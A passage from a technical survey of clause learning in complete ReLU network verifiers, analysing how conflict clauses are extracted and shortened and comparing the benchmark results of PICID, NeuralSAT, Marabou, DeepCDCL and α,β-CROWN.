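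In a fully connected network, this procedure can collect many phases. The input of a second-layer neuron is a weighted sum of all the first-layer outputs, so its upper bound uses the upper bounds of outputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of those with negative weights. Suppose ten splits have made ten first-layer neurons inactive, which lowers the upper bounds of their outputs to zero. If the signs of the weights are random, about five of the ten splits affect the upper bound of any given second-layer neuron. A refutation that uses five such bounds leaves out a particular split only if the corresponding weight is negative in all five sums, which has a probability of 1 in 32. Nearly all ten splits therefore end up in the clause, even if most of them tightened the bounds very little. In deeper layers, each bound can also add the splits that affected any of the bounds it was computed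 from.

A convolutional layer spreads these dependencies more slowly, because each of its neurons has only a few inputs, but long clauses can still occur. Ehlers tested whether noise of up to 12% per pixel could make a small, partly convolutional network mistake a 3 for a 4. Planet learned long clauses despite elastic filtering and reached its four-hour limit without an answer. Ehlers took the long clauses as a sign that the problem was hard, but this is a single query and he doesn't report how long the clauses were.

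### Using slack to drop weak contributions

A refutation only requires the largest value of the left side to be below zero. There is often slack between that value and zero, which the verifier can use to remove literals.

Suppose this value is −0.3 and the certificate uses five splits. For each split, the verifier can calculate how much restoring the variable's original bound would raise the value. If the five amounts are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.4, the first four add up to 0.25. Without those four splits the value is still −0.05, so the certificate refutes the subproblem with the fifth split alone. A few additions have shortened the clause from five literals to one. The calculation is this simple only if each split affects the certificate directly. If a split also supports a lemma that the certificate uses, the verifier has to remove that lemma or prove it without the split.

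Isac and colleagues developed this idea for lemmas, to shorten proofs. Their algorithm sorts the lemmas behind a certificate by their contribution and removes them, smallest first, until the slack is used up. This removes as many lemmas as possible from that certificate. As printed, the algorithm also allows the removed contributions to equal the slack exactly. This is fine for a lemma's certificate, which only has to reach the lemma's bound, but not for a refuted subproblem. In the third certificate of the example, the value is −1 and the split on neuron 2 contributes 1, so removing that split leaves a value of 0, which is not a contradiction.

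Removing the most lemmas from each certificate doesn't always give the shortest proof. Isac and colleagues describe a lemma with a slack of 1 that depends on two others, with contributions of 0.5 and 0.6. Either one can be removed, but not both. If the proof uses the 0.5 lemma elsewhere, it is better to remove the 0.6 lemma, although its contribution is larger. Similarly, dropping a phase from one certificate doesn't shorten a clause that already contains that phase, so the verifier should use the slack to drop a phase that isn't yet in the clause.

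The measurements suggest that slack is common. The table shows the average number of certificates per proof, counting certificates for both refuted subproblems and lemmas.

| Networks | Full proof | Without unused lemmas | After using slack as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 |
| Digit classifier | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 |

Most of the lemmas played no part in any refutation, so tracing the dependencies was enough to remove them. Using the slack then shortened the certificates by another 11% on the collision-avoidance networks and 42% on the digit classifier, which has seven layers of 250 neurons. These figures measure proof length, and clauses may shrink less because the remaining lemmas may still depend on most of the splits.

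PICID uses slack only to remove lemmas. It adds the phases from splits to the clause before removing lemmas and doesn't reconsider those phases. In the example it would return v₃, although there is enough slack to restore the original bound on c₃, which would raise the value only from −2 to −1.

The first version of the PICID paper also described a way to remove phases, based on QuickXplain, an algorithm that shrinks a conflict by repeatedly dividing it in half. QuickXplain normally needs a new consistency check for each candidate, which here would mean another verification query. Isac and colleagues instead test whether the old certificate still gives a negative value under the candidate's phases, which takes one weighted sum.

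Suppose a conflict has eight splits and the certificate depends on only the first and third. The procedure tests splits 1 to 4, finds them sufficient, and discards the other four. It then tests splits 1 and 2, which are not sufficient. A third test shows that splits 1 to 3 are sufficient, so the procedure discards split 4. A fourth shows that splits 1 and 3 are sufficient, so it also discards split 2. The procedure tries to discard the latest splits first because Isac and colleagues want clauses that prune the tree at shallow depths.

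The test can reject a smaller conflict that a different certificate would have proved. It also uses only the bounds from the query and the chosen phases, so it may fail if the refutation depends on lemmas. As printed, the procedure never tries to remove a literal that is left by itself. If the certificate in the last example had needed splits 2 and 3, the procedure would have returned splits 1, 2 and 3. In the example with neurons 2 and 3, the clause v₃ would remain, even though one more test would have shown it to be empty.

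Using up the slack also leaves less protection against rounding errors. In the 2022 experiments, 77 of about 1.46 million certificates failed when a separate program checked them. An SMT solver with exact arithmetic then confirmed that all 77 subproblems were UNSAT, so the trivial clause would have been correct in each case, but a shorter clause taken from the faulty certificate might not have been. An incorrect clause can do more damage than an error in a single subproblem, because the solver applies the clause elsewhere in the search. PICID therefore checks each certificate before using it in a proof.

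### Why a zero multiplier is not enough

In a verifier based on bound propagation, the multipliers β take the place of the certificate. Splits with a zero multiplier are candidates for removal from the clause, and BICCOS recomputes the bound before removing them.

A network with two neurons in a row shows what can go wrong. The first neuron receives an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs f₁. The second receives f₁ − 0.5 and outputs f₂, and a counterexample needs f₂ > 0.2. Suppose the verifier makes the first neuron inactive and recomputes the bounds. Since f₁ is now 0, the second neuron's input is −0.5, so that neuron is stable, f₂ is 0, and the verifier closes the subproblem. In the final pass, the output is the constant 0, which no multiplier can improve, so β is zero.

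If the verifier dropped the split for that reason, it would learn the empty clause and declare the property proved. But x = 1 gives f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.5, which is a real counterexample. The correct clause is v₁. The refutation used the second neuron's bounds, which depended on the split. The verifier had computed those bounds before the final pass and then treated them as given.

The shortcut is unsafe even if the verifier keeps the second neuron's original bounds. That neuron's input ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the triangle relaxation gives f₂ ≤ 0.5f₁. The verifier replaces f₁ with 0, which is valid only in the inactive phase, and again reaches f₂ ≤ 0 with a zero multiplier. Before omitting a split, the verifier therefore has to check that the linear function it used for that neuron is valid in both phases, and that no bound it relied on was computed under the split. It could record these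 dependencies for every hidden bound, as Marabou does with its lemmas, or drop the split and recompute the bound, as BICCOS does.

Planet largely avoids this problem because it keeps one relaxation for the whole tree, so a conflict can depend only on the phases added to that relaxation. Recomputing the triangles in each subproblem can make a refutation possible, but it can also make the explanation longer, because each new triangle may depend on all the splits made so far.

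## Whether a learned clause prunes what bounds would not

Even a short clause that is quick to extract saves work only if the search would otherwise reach the same combination of phases again and checking the clause takes less time than recomputing the bound that refutes that combination. The second condition is usually easy to meet because unit propagation takes little computation. According to Ferrari and colleagues, the number of subproblems often approximates the total bounding time well, so counting subproblems is a reasonable way to judge what a clause saves.

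### Trivial clauses in a depth-first search

Suppose a depth-first search makes k decisions and refutes the resulting subproblem. The trivial clause negates all k decisions. When the solver undoes the last one, the other k − 1 literals are still false, so unit propagation puts the last neuron in its opposite phase. A solver without learning would also try that phase next. If the solver refutes that phase too, it learns a second trivial clause that differs from the first only in the sign of the last literal. Resolving the two gives a clause that negates the first k − 1 decisions, which flips decision k − 1 in the same way. Without restarts, the search therefore visits the same subproblems in the same order as chronological backtracking, but also has to store the clauses.

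Restarts can make trivial clauses useful. If one run refutes the case in which n₁, n₂ and n₃ are all active, and the next run starts by making n₃ and n₁ active, the clause forces n₂ to be inactive without a bound computation. Isac and colleagues combined their trivial clauses with restarts and VSIDS, so a speedup from that combination wouldn't contradict the argument.

The small search tree that Duong and colleagues use to illustrate clause learning also seems to depend on a restart. The solver makes x₁ and x₂ active, then flips x₂, and the stored clause v₂ ∨ v₃ fixes x₃. But a conflict can produce this clause only if x₂ and x₃ are both inactive, and before the flip the run has explored only cases where x₂ is active, so the clause must come from an earlier run.

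### A tree with one short conflict

Suppose the verifier splits neurons a, b, c and d in that order, trying the active phase first. Suppose also that a and d can't both be active, whatever the phases of b and c, and that when d is inactive, the bounds close a subproblem only after the verifier has fixed both b and c. The table shows the number of leaves below "a active" and the number of bound computations there, one for each set of phases the verifier examines.

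| Search | Leaves | Bound computations |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 8 | 14 |
| Clause ¬a ∨ ¬d, continuing from the latest decision | 5 | 8 |
| Clause ¬a ∨ ¬d, with a backjump to a | 5 | 10 |
| No learning, d split right after a | 5 | 8 |
| No learning, bounds fix d as soon as a is active | 4 | 6 |

The learned clause lets the verifier refute "a and d active" once instead of four times, once for each combination of b and c. Here learning makes up for a poor order of splits. If the verifier split d right after a, it would meet the conflict only once even without the clause. This is a small instance of Chen and van Beek's result that some order always makes backjumping unnecessary. A heuristic that computes a bound for both sides of each candidate split could find this order, because the side with d active closes immediately.

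The backjump does slightly worse than continuing, because it discards the decisions on b and c and the verifier has to bound some of those cases again. Such repetition adds little to a SAT solver's running time, but it noticeably slows a verifier unless the verifier uses the jump to split on better neurons.

Extracting the clause reduces the saving further. Elastic filtering needs three extra LP solves for a clause with two literals, and this clause saves at most six bound computations. If an LP solve took twice as long as a bound computation, learning the clause would save no time in this tree.

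### What the bounds on hidden neurons leave out

The last row of the table is the best case, where bounds under "a active" leave d unstable even though the two phases conflict. One reason this can happen is that the refutation uses the property, whereas basic bound propagation computes the bounds on hidden neurons from the input region and the splits alone.

In the two-neuron network, when x₃ is active, the input of x₄ can still take any value from −4 to 2, so bounds leave x₄ unstable. The clause ¬v₃ ∨ ¬v₄ makes x₄ inactive, because no counterexample has both neurons active. This clause depends on the output property, which the bounds on x₄ don't take into account. A verifier could include the negated property when it bounds hidden neurons, as Planet does before its search, but it would have to repeat that computation under new splits, whereas it can reuse the clause.

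Liu and colleagues describe a search in which a few conflicts of this size settled the query. The network classifies digits and has two layers of 256 neurons. Marabou alone explored 179 states and refuted 90 paths, while DeepCDCL, which uses Marabou to check subproblems, explored 17 states and refuted five paths. With p, q and r for the three neurons involved, the steps were:

1. A first conflict shows that p can't be active.
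2. A second shows that q can't be active while p is inactive, so q must be inactive.
3. With q inactive, Marabou finds that r can't be active either.
4. A last conflict rules out p and r both being inactive, so the answer is UNSAT.

Liu and colleagues chose this case to explain their speedups, so it may not be typical. Look-ahead might also have found the first conflict, since it involves a single neuron. A verifier that tried p at the root would have closed the active side immediately if its bound were tight enough. Conflicts between two neurons are harder to find by look-ahead because there are far more pairs to try than single neurons.

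### How much a clause with sixteen literals removes

Duong and colleagues observe that NeuralSAT ranks better on large networks than on small ones, and conjecture that learned clauses are the reason. In a network of n neurons, a clause with c literals can block 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ phase assignments. Their largest network has 62,464 neurons and the clauses average 16 literals, so a clause of average length blocks 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments.

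That count of blocked assignments is correct, but it is a poor measure of pruning. The clause blocks one in 65,536 (2⁻¹⁶) of the 2⁶²⁴⁶⁴ possible assignments. It would block the same share in a network of 100 neurons, because each extra neuron doubles both the blocked assignments and the total.

Branch and bound without clause learning also rules out 2⁶²⁴⁴⁸ assignments when it closes a subproblem after 16 splits. A learned clause prunes more only if it has fewer literals than the path to the subproblem had decisions. A clause with 16 literals blocks 16 times as many assignments as closing the subproblem did if the path had 20 decisions, but exactly the same ones if the path had 16. Duong and colleagues report the clauses' average length but not the depth of the paths they came from.

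Many of the blocked assignments could never have come up. The count of 62,464 includes stable neurons, which the verifier never splits. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) notes that the number of subproblems may grow exponentially in the number of unstable neurons, so the relevant exponent is that number. Even among unstable neurons, no input can produce many of the combinations. In a network with two inputs and ten first-layer neurons, each of those neurons changes phase along a line in the input plane. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 pieces, so at least 968 of the 1,024 combinations are impossible. Bounds may also refute a combination before the verifier has decided all the neurons in the clause.

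In NeuralSAT's favour, some of its learned clauses may be very short, even though the average length is 16 literals. If half had two literals and half had 30, the average would still be 16, but each short clause would block a quarter of all assignments and each long one about one in a billion.

A clause that blocks a small share of assignments can still remove a much larger share of the search, because the search doesn't visit assignments evenly. A clause consists of phases that the verifier chose to split on, and the search may spend most of its time where those phases hold. Suppose the tree from the table lies below fourteen other splits, and that the opposite side of each of these splits closes at once, as does the side where a is inactive. Without learning, the whole tree has 14 + 1 + 8 = 23 leaves. If the conflict between a and d needs all fourteen earlier phases, the clause has sixteen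 literals and blocks one assignment in 65,536, but it removes three of the 23 leaves, about 13%.

A clause can also prune much less than the share of assignments it blocks suggests. If the verifier splits a and then d, the clause ¬a ∨ ¬d blocks a quarter of all assignments but removes no leaf from the search tree. So neither a large nor a small share predicts how much search a clause avoids. To measure that, researchers would have to count how often stored clauses fix a phase or close a subproblem, and estimate how much search each event avoided. Elsaleh and colleagues made the first of these counts for clauses passed between queries.

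### Dependencies between neurons

Short clauses are most valuable when they hold before any split. Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, look for them directly instead of learning them from conflicts. They call one unstable neuron dependent on another if fixing the other's phase also fixes its own. For example, the dependency "if n₁ is inactive, n₂ is active" is the clause n₁ ∨ n₂.

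For two neurons in the same layer, the verifier Venus computes the range of each neuron's input at the points where the other's input is zero. In the two-neuron network, the input of x₃ is at least 0.5 where the input of x₄ is zero, and the input of x₄ is at most −1 where the input of x₃ is zero. The two lines on which the neurons change phase therefore don't cross inside the input region. They divide it into three pieces instead of four, and the missing piece is "x₃ inactive, x₄ active". Venus could derive the clause ¬v₄ ∨ v₃ from this before the search begins.

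For neurons in consecutive layers, Venus checks what follows when the earlier neuron is inactive. Suppose a later neuron receives f₁ − f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are outputs of earlier neurons, f₁ lies between 0 and 2, and f₂ lies between 0 and 1. Its input then ranges from −1 to 2. If the neuron that outputs f₂ is inactive, f₂ is zero and the input can't be negative, so the later neuron is active. Fixing the f₂ neuron as active doesn't determine the later neuron's state, because f₂ can still take any value from 0 to 1.

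Dependencies between consecutive layers do not in general imply all those between layers further apart, although Botoeva and colleagues claim they do. Suppose the first neuron's output f₁ lies between 0 and 1, a second neuron receives f₁ + t with t between −0.5 and 0.5, and a third receives the second's output minus 1. If the first neuron is inactive, the second outputs at most 0.5, so the third is inactive. But the second stays unstable, so no chain of dependencies between consecutive layers connects the first to the third. Venus misses this dependency, though its answers remain correct. Learning from conflicts could still find it if the search refutes the case in which the first neuron is inactive and the third is active.

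Such relations seem to be uncommon at the start of the search. Botoeva and colleagues say that one neuron rarely determines another while most are still unstable, so Venus looks for dependencies during the search, after it has fixed some phases. The resulting constraint holds only under those phases, so the clause has to include them. A dependency found after ten splits becomes a clause with twelve literals, which excludes a quarter of the phase combinations inside that subproblem but only one in 4,096 overall.

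This also limits how much dependencies add when the bounds are already good. A verifier that recomputes the bounds on all hidden neurons after each split finds the consequences of dependencies between consecutive layers without storing a clause. To find those within a layer, it needs bounds that account for the split's inequality, as bounds with β multipliers do. Venus adds its dependencies to a MIP, where they supply information that the solver's relaxation lacks.

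Botoeva and colleagues tested this on 100 images with a digit classifier with two layers of 512 neurons. The average times cover only the images that every configuration verified.

| Configuration | Images solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard MIP encoding | 98 | 38.15 s |
| With dependencies | 98 | 25.81 s |
| With stronger cuts for single neurons | 100 | 36.02 s |
| Everything, including input splitting | 100 | 26.52 s |

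Dependencies cut the average time by about a third but didn't increase the number of images solved. The stronger single-neuron cuts added two solved images but saved little time on the rest. The time needed to search for dependencies grows with the square of the layer size, and Venus did best when it ran the search at only about one in 4,000 to 7,000 of the points where Gurobi allowed it to intervene. So even two-literal relations can take too long to find if the verifier looks for them at every step.

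*Towards Scalable Complete Verification of Relu Neural Networks via Dependency-based Branching* (2021) describes a later verifier that uses dependencies between neurons to choose its splits, so that the MIPs for the resulting subproblems need fewer integer variables. Here the short relations improve the order of splits, which is the other remedy in the tree with a and d.

### Activation patterns and networks with few inputs

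When a query excludes an activation pattern, the user supplies a clause that no bound would reveal, because it doesn't follow from the network's weights. How much the clause prunes depends on how the excluded pattern overlaps with the phases the query requires. Suppose a query requires n₁ active, n₂ inactive and n₃ active, and excludes the pattern "n₁ active, n₂ inactive, n₄ active". The first two phases already match, so unit propagation makes n₄ inactive before the first split. If the excluded pattern also required n₃ to be inactive, the clause would be true from the start and prune nothing. If the pattern covers many neurons that the query leaves open, the clause is long and can't fix a phase until the search has matched all but one of the pattern's phases. Isac and colleagues tested queries of this kind with one and two excluded patterns.

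Having few inputs also favours short conflicts, at least in the first layer. Each phase of a first-layer neuron restricts the input to one side of a hyperplane. By Helly's theorem, if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no common point, then some d + 1 of them have none. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so any impossible combination of first-layer phases contains an impossible combination of at most six, however many splits the verifier has made. For a digit classifier with 784 pixels, the theorem's limit is 785 phases, which is too large to be useful.

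The guarantee is weaker in deeper layers. A second-layer neuron's input is linear only once the first-layer phases are fixed, so a conflict in the second layer may also depend on many of those phases. A refutation that relies on the property usually involves the deeper layers too.

In networks with few inputs, input splitting is the strongest alternative to clause learning, because halving one input's range can stabilise many neurons at once. Botoeva and colleagues relied on such splits for the collision-avoidance networks and switched off the dependency analysis. Liu and colleagues split the input region a limited number of times before using clauses, because this made verification much faster when there were few inputs. Short conflicts may be common in these networks, but they may do little to help the search after input splitting.

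### Binarised networks

CDCL has an easier task when the network itself is Boolean. In a fully binarised network, weights and hidden activations take only the values +1 and −1. A neuron outputs +1 when enough of its inputs agree with its weights. Consider a neuron y that has three inputs with weight +1 and outputs +1 if at least two of them are +1. Writing "true" for +1, six clauses describe it exactly:

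- ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ y, and the same for the other two pairs of inputs
- x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ ¬y, and the same for the other two pairs

Once two inputs are true, unit propagation sets y to true and records the reason. Conflict analysis can then trace a contradiction through the layers without an LP solver. A ReLU verifier's initial clauses do not allow comparable inferences.

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) took advantage of this with a SAT solver that handles "at least k of these" constraints directly instead of expanding them into many clauses. It reported verification hundreds to thousands of times faster than exact verification of real-valued networks with the same architectures. This speedup doesn't measure what clause learning would do for ReLU networks, because the networks differ and Jia and Rinard trained theirs to be easy for the solver. *An SMT-Based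 Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu and colleagues, 2021) extended Marabou to networks that mix binarised and real-valued parts. Verifying such networks requires arithmetic again, so it also requires the bounds and explanations that a ReLU verifier needs.

### What proof complexity leaves open

Nobody appears to have proved how many subproblems branch and bound needs on ReLU networks with and without learned clauses. One can encode a Boolean formula as a ReLU network, because when x and y are 0 or 1, the clause x ∨ y holds exactly when ReLU(1 − x − y) is zero. This encoding does not by itself show that the exponential gap between search with and without clause learning, known for some SAT formulas, carries over to branch and bound.

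A learned clause would prune cases that bounds would not if the verifier split only on the neurons that represent the variables and used only the linear inequalities for the clauses, such as x + y ≥ 1. When unit propagation stops without a conflict, every clause not yet satisfied has at least two open literals. Setting all open variables to 1/2 then satisfies every inequality, so the LP solver can't refute any case that unit propagation doesn't. But a real verifier can also split on the neuron that represents a clause, which separates x + y ≤ 1 from x + y ≥ 1. A SAT solver can't make this distinction with a single decision on x or y. Such splits might shorten the search tree enough to remove the advantage of clause learning on some formulas, and a proof that clause learning helps for ReLU networks would have to rule that out.

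## What the experiments show and what they leave open

No theorem establishes how much search a learned clause saves on ReLU networks, so the case for clause learning depends on measurements. The ideal experiment would run one verifier with and without clause learning, keeping its bounds, branching heuristic and restarts the same. None of the main studies does quite that, but several come close in different ways, and comparing them gives some idea of where the gains come from.

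UNSAT queries are a better test of clause learning than SAT queries because the verifier has to rule out every subproblem. On a SAT query, it can stop at the first counterexample, which it may find early by luck, or through an adversarial attack (a quick numerical search for a bad input) before branching begins.

### Restarting with learned clauses

The most impressive figure for NeuralSAT's design, a 53% increase in the number of problems solved, comes from an experiment on restarts. In 2023 Duong and colleagues built a set of hard robustness problems. They took a classifier for CIFAR, a collection of small colour photographs, varied its architecture to obtain 42 networks, and removed the problems that α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB could solve within 20 seconds. That left 60 problems, all UNSAT. With a limit of half an hour per problem, the full version of NeuralSAT solved 58 and a version without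 restarts solved 38.

Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment doesn't show how restarts perform without them. Duong and colleagues expected restarts to do little for a verifier that discards its clauses, but they didn't test one. Restarts may help a lot just by escaping a bad early split. Suppose each random order of splits has an even chance of finishing before the first restart is due, and otherwise doesn't finish within the time limit. A verifier that never restarts then solves 30 of 60 problems on average. One that restarts up to three times and keeps no clauses gets four attempts at each problem and solves about 56, which is a larger gain than Duong and colleagues measured.

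Duong and colleagues' counts of search steps suggest that stored clauses play a modest role. With restarts, the median number of iterations fell by 11% and the median number of decisions by 9%, even though a restarted search repeats some earlier work. If the clauses had cut off large parts of the tree on a typical problem, both numbers should have fallen further. However, the medians may not reflect big savings on the hardest problems, and the paper doesn't explain how runs that reached the time limit were counted. Such runs stop early, so including them would make the saving look smaller than it was.

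In the first version of the PICID paper (2025), Isac and colleagues added the same techniques in a different order. On the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, Marabou took 6,551 seconds on average without clause learning. Adding clause learning cut the average by 61%, to 2,550 seconds. Adding VSIDS and restarts then cut that average by 14%, to 2,204 seconds.

This is the best evidence that clauses are useful without restarts, but it has two weaknesses. The first step also moved the search from Marabou's own loop to a SAT solver, which adds backjumping and may change the order of splits. In addition, Marabou ran in this comparison without parallel search or symbolic bound tightening, a form of bound propagation. Tighter bounds might have closed many of the same subproblems without clauses.

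### Trivial clauses and shorter ones

Isac and colleagues also tested how much the quality of the clauses matters. They ran four configurations on a robotics benchmark, with these average times for the UNSAT queries:

| Configuration | Average time |
|---|---|
| Marabou without clause learning | 8.29 s |
| Trivial clauses | 3.18 s |
| Clauses from Gurobi's infeasible subsystems | 3.09 s |
| Clauses from proofs | 2.34 s |

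Using trivial clauses reduces the time from 8.29 to 3.18 seconds, which is 5.11 of the 5.95 seconds saved by the best configuration. However, all three configurations with clauses also used restarts and VSIDS. Trivial clauses would prune nothing without restarts, and VSIDS changes the order of splits. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from the clauses, the restarts or VSIDS.

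Switching from trivial clauses to the shorter clauses derived from proofs cut the average time by 26%. This is probably the best available measurement of how much shorter clauses help, because the rest of the search method stayed the same. Some of the gain may not come from pruning, though, because shorter clauses also make VSIDS scores more informative.

Gurobi's clauses cut the average running time by only 3% compared with trivial clauses. That average includes the time Gurobi takes to find the clauses, so it doesn't measure their benefit alone.

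The gain is also limited to the UNSAT queries, which the averages imply were about 9% of the robotics queries. On the SAT queries, the version with trivial clauses was slower than plain Marabou, at 0.09 seconds instead of 0.05. The average over all queries still fell from 0.81 to 0.38 seconds, because the few UNSAT queries took most of the time.

On ACAS Xu, Isac and colleagues also tried to further shorten the clauses derived from proofs, but this made the verifier slower. Each test in their shortening procedure takes little compute because it needs only a weighted sum, so the shorter clauses must have saved very little search. Either the clauses were already about as short as this procedure could make them, or the literals it removed had little effect on the search.

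### Adding clause learning to Marabou

DeepCDCL and PICID both use Marabou to check subproblems, so comparing them with Marabou keeps the arithmetic similar. In 2024 Liu and colleagues tested DeepCDCL on ACAS Xu, with 45 networks and four properties, and on 470 tasks with classifiers for MNIST handwritten digits. They had already removed 97 digit tasks on which an attack found a counterexample. All runs used 20 threads. DeepCDCL used ten to search and ten to extract clauses, which put it at a disadvantage if the clauses were useless.

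On ACAS Xu, DeepCDCL solved 47 more UNSAT tasks and two more SAT tasks than Marabou, and it was more than ten times faster on 24 tasks. On the digit classifiers, it solved four more UNSAT tasks and ran one UNSAT task 1,478 times faster, but it solved six fewer SAT tasks. Liu and colleagues attribute the lower SAT count to DeepCDCL staying in a subtree that has no counterexample until it has refuted the whole subtree, while Marabou's threads spread out over more of the search space.

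The tools differ in more than learning. DeepCDCL also splits the input region, which helps most when a network has few inputs, and Liu and colleagues simplified the data that Marabou keeps for backtracking. Input splitting could explain why DeepCDCL gained so much more on ACAS Xu than on the digit classifiers, but so could short conflicts, which few inputs also favour. A run with input splits and no learned clauses would have helped to decide between them, but Liu and colleagues report none.

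On one digit query, DeepCDCL explored 17 states and Marabou explored 179. This is better evidence that clauses prune the search than a shorter running time would be, since simpler data structures can make each step faster but can't reduce the number of states.

In the most recent comparison, from the 2026 version of their paper, Isac and colleagues ran PICID against the proof-producing version of Marabou, which they adapted to write proofs in the same format. Both ran on one core. The table shows how many UNSAT queries each solved and the average verification time over the queries that every configuration solved.

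| Benchmark | Queries (SAT and UNSAT) | Marabou | PICID |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 84 solved, 646.6 s | 98 solved, 255.7 s |
| Cersyve (certificates for controllers) | 20 | 8 solved, 252.8 s | 9 solved, 90.4 s |
| SafeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 204 solved, 115.5 s | 249 solved, 19.1 s |
| MNIST digit classifiers | 540 | 166 solved, 336.1 s | 212 solved, 57.6 s |

PICID was 2.5 to 6 times faster on UNSAT queries and solved more of them on every benchmark. The extra answer on Cersyve is weak evidence, because PICID wrongly answered UNSAT on a query for which Marabou found a counterexample. The 46 additional answers on MNIST may come from a handful of difficult images, because the 540 queries come from only 60 properties. PICID can't yet handle properties that join several conditions with "or", so Isac and colleagues divided each robustness property into nine queries, one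 per wrong digit.

Results on SAT queries were again mixed. PICID solved 50 more on SafeNLP but seven fewer on MNIST, where it also took almost twice as long on average.

Isac and colleagues say that this design lets them measure the effects of CDCL and parallel solving separately, and it does, because they also ran PICID on 16 cores. It then solved 109 UNSAT queries on ACAS Xu and 267 on SafeNLP, but only 200 on MNIST, 12 fewer than on one core. However, "CDCL" here still covers several changes. PICID replaces Marabou's search loop with CaDiCaL, mixes VSIDS with Marabou's other branching heuristics, and learns clauses. It also writes the proof of a lemma only if a refutation needs it, which may save some writing time. The 2026 experiment has no version with trivial clauses, although in 2025 that version had already achieved most of the speedup on the robotics queries.

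The proofs improved more clearly. The independent checker Carcara checked PICID's proofs 3.3 to 4.6 times as fast as Marabou's. Anyone who needs checkable answers benefits from this, whichever part of PICID is responsible. Isac and colleagues couldn't compare these proofs with NeuralSAT's because of technical problems, but they expect NeuralSAT to be faster and its proofs to be far less detailed.

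All of these networks are small. The largest in the PICID experiment has 1,024 neurons, whereas the CIFAR networks that Duong and colleagues used have between 9,000 and 62,000.

### Clause learning against tighter bounds

A comparison with Marabou shows whether learning improves Marabou, but the argument against learning is about verifiers with tighter bounds. Duong and colleagues compared NeuralSAT with several such verifiers in 2023. The table shows the number of UNSAT problems each tool verified, with the number known to be UNSAT in brackets. A dash means the tool didn't work on that benchmark.

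| Verifier | ACAS Xu (139) | MNIST (56) | CIFAR 2020 (149) | ResNet (49) | Hard CIFAR (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 56 | 148 | 49 | 60 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 | 34 | 144 | 38 | 58 |
| MN-BaB | 105 | 36 | 145 | 34 | 47 |
| nnenum | 139 | 39 | 50 | – | – |
| Marabou, 2021 version | 138 | 35 | – | – | – |
| Marabou, 2022 version | 97 | 29 | – | – | – |

NeuralSAT was the only tool in this comparison that learned clauses, and α,β-CROWN beat it on all five benchmarks. The two tools are fairly comparable because they compute bounds with the same library. On the hard CIFAR problems, α,β-CROWN solved all 60 and NeuralSAT solved 58, so NeuralSAT could not have come out ahead there however much clause learning helped. Without restarts, NeuralSAT solved 38 of these problems, fewer than either α,β-CROWN or MN-BaB, so clause learning alone did not make its search competitive.

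The result is also weak evidence against clause learning. α,β-CROWN had been in development for more than four years, and its developers had tuned about ten parameters for each benchmark. NeuralSAT was an early prototype that Duong and colleagues ran without tuning.

The table doesn't support their further claim that CDCL helps verification scale to large networks. They base it on NeuralSAT handling the CIFAR and ResNet problems when Marabou could not, but Marabou reported errors on every problem in CIFAR 2020, so those benchmarks don't compare the two search methods. α,β-CROWN and MN-BaB handled the same networks without learning clauses.

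The two Marabou rows show roughly how much factors other than clause learning can matter. Neither version learned clauses, yet the 2021 version verified 41 more ACAS Xu problems than the 2022 version. A difference of that size between a tool that learns clauses and one that doesn't could easily have another cause.

In 2025 Isac and colleagues made another comparison with tight bounds, using queries that require or exclude neural activation patterns. This time they ran Marabou with the optimisations they had switched off for the other tests. Each cell gives the number of queries the tool solved and its average time on those queries.

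| Scenario | Answer | Marabou with clause learning | Optimised Marabou | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAT | 37, 2,006 s | 47, 1,918 s | 188, 3.6 s |
| 2 | SAT | 396, 1,150 s | 239, 240 s | 506, 3.1 s |
| 3a | SAT | 612, 1,044 s | 408, 253 s | 156, 6.1 s |
| 3b | UNSAT | 1,020, 430 s | 1,020, 10 s | 1,018, 766 s |

In scenarios 2 and 3a, the version with clause learning solved 157 and 204 more queries than optimised Marabou, as Isac and colleagues had expected. Its average times there were longer, probably because the additional queries were harder. In scenario 1, optimised Marabou solved ten more queries.

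In scenario 3b, the only UNSAT one, both versions solved all 1,020 queries, but optimised Marabou was 43 times faster. This is what we would expect from the argument for tight bounds, because if bounds settle a query in ten seconds, there is hardly any search left for a clause to shorten. The version with clause learning did not have those bounds, so the experiment doesn't show whether clauses would help alongside them. Testing a third version with both would have shown this.

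NeuralSAT's results on the SAT queries don't show whether clause learning helps, because its adversarial attack found every counterexample. When Isac and colleagues switched the attack off, NeuralSAT solved none of these queries.

### Competition placements

α,β-CROWN finished first in VNN-COMP in both 2021 and 2022, and MN-BaB came second in 2022. Marabou, still without clause learning, was second in 2023. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the latest edition, α,β-CROWN is again first among 13 tools. Vibecheck is second, PyRAT third and NeuralSAT fourth. Marabou is not on the list. The descriptions of Vibecheck and PyRAT mention branch and bound but no clause learning.

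The winner, α,β-CROWN, also learns from conflicts now that it includes BICCOS. The ranking therefore no longer compares tools that use conflicts with tools that discard them, and the fourth-place result does not show that clause learning is too weak to win.

The scoring makes speed matter less than it does in the experiments above. A tool gets ten points for each correct answer within the time limit and loses 150 for a wrong one, with no bonus for speed. If clause learning halves the time on a query the verifier would have solved anyway, the score doesn't change. The organisers also scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 points. If that tool solves everything, each of the 12 Cersyve queries is worth 8.3 points, and each of the 1,080 SafeNLP queries is worth less than 0.1.

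A tool's ranking also depends on which benchmarks it supports. NeuralSAT took part in all 24 benchmarks of the regular track, while nnenum took part in 12 and finished eleventh. Some of the networks use functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid, which have no active or inactive phase for a clause to record.

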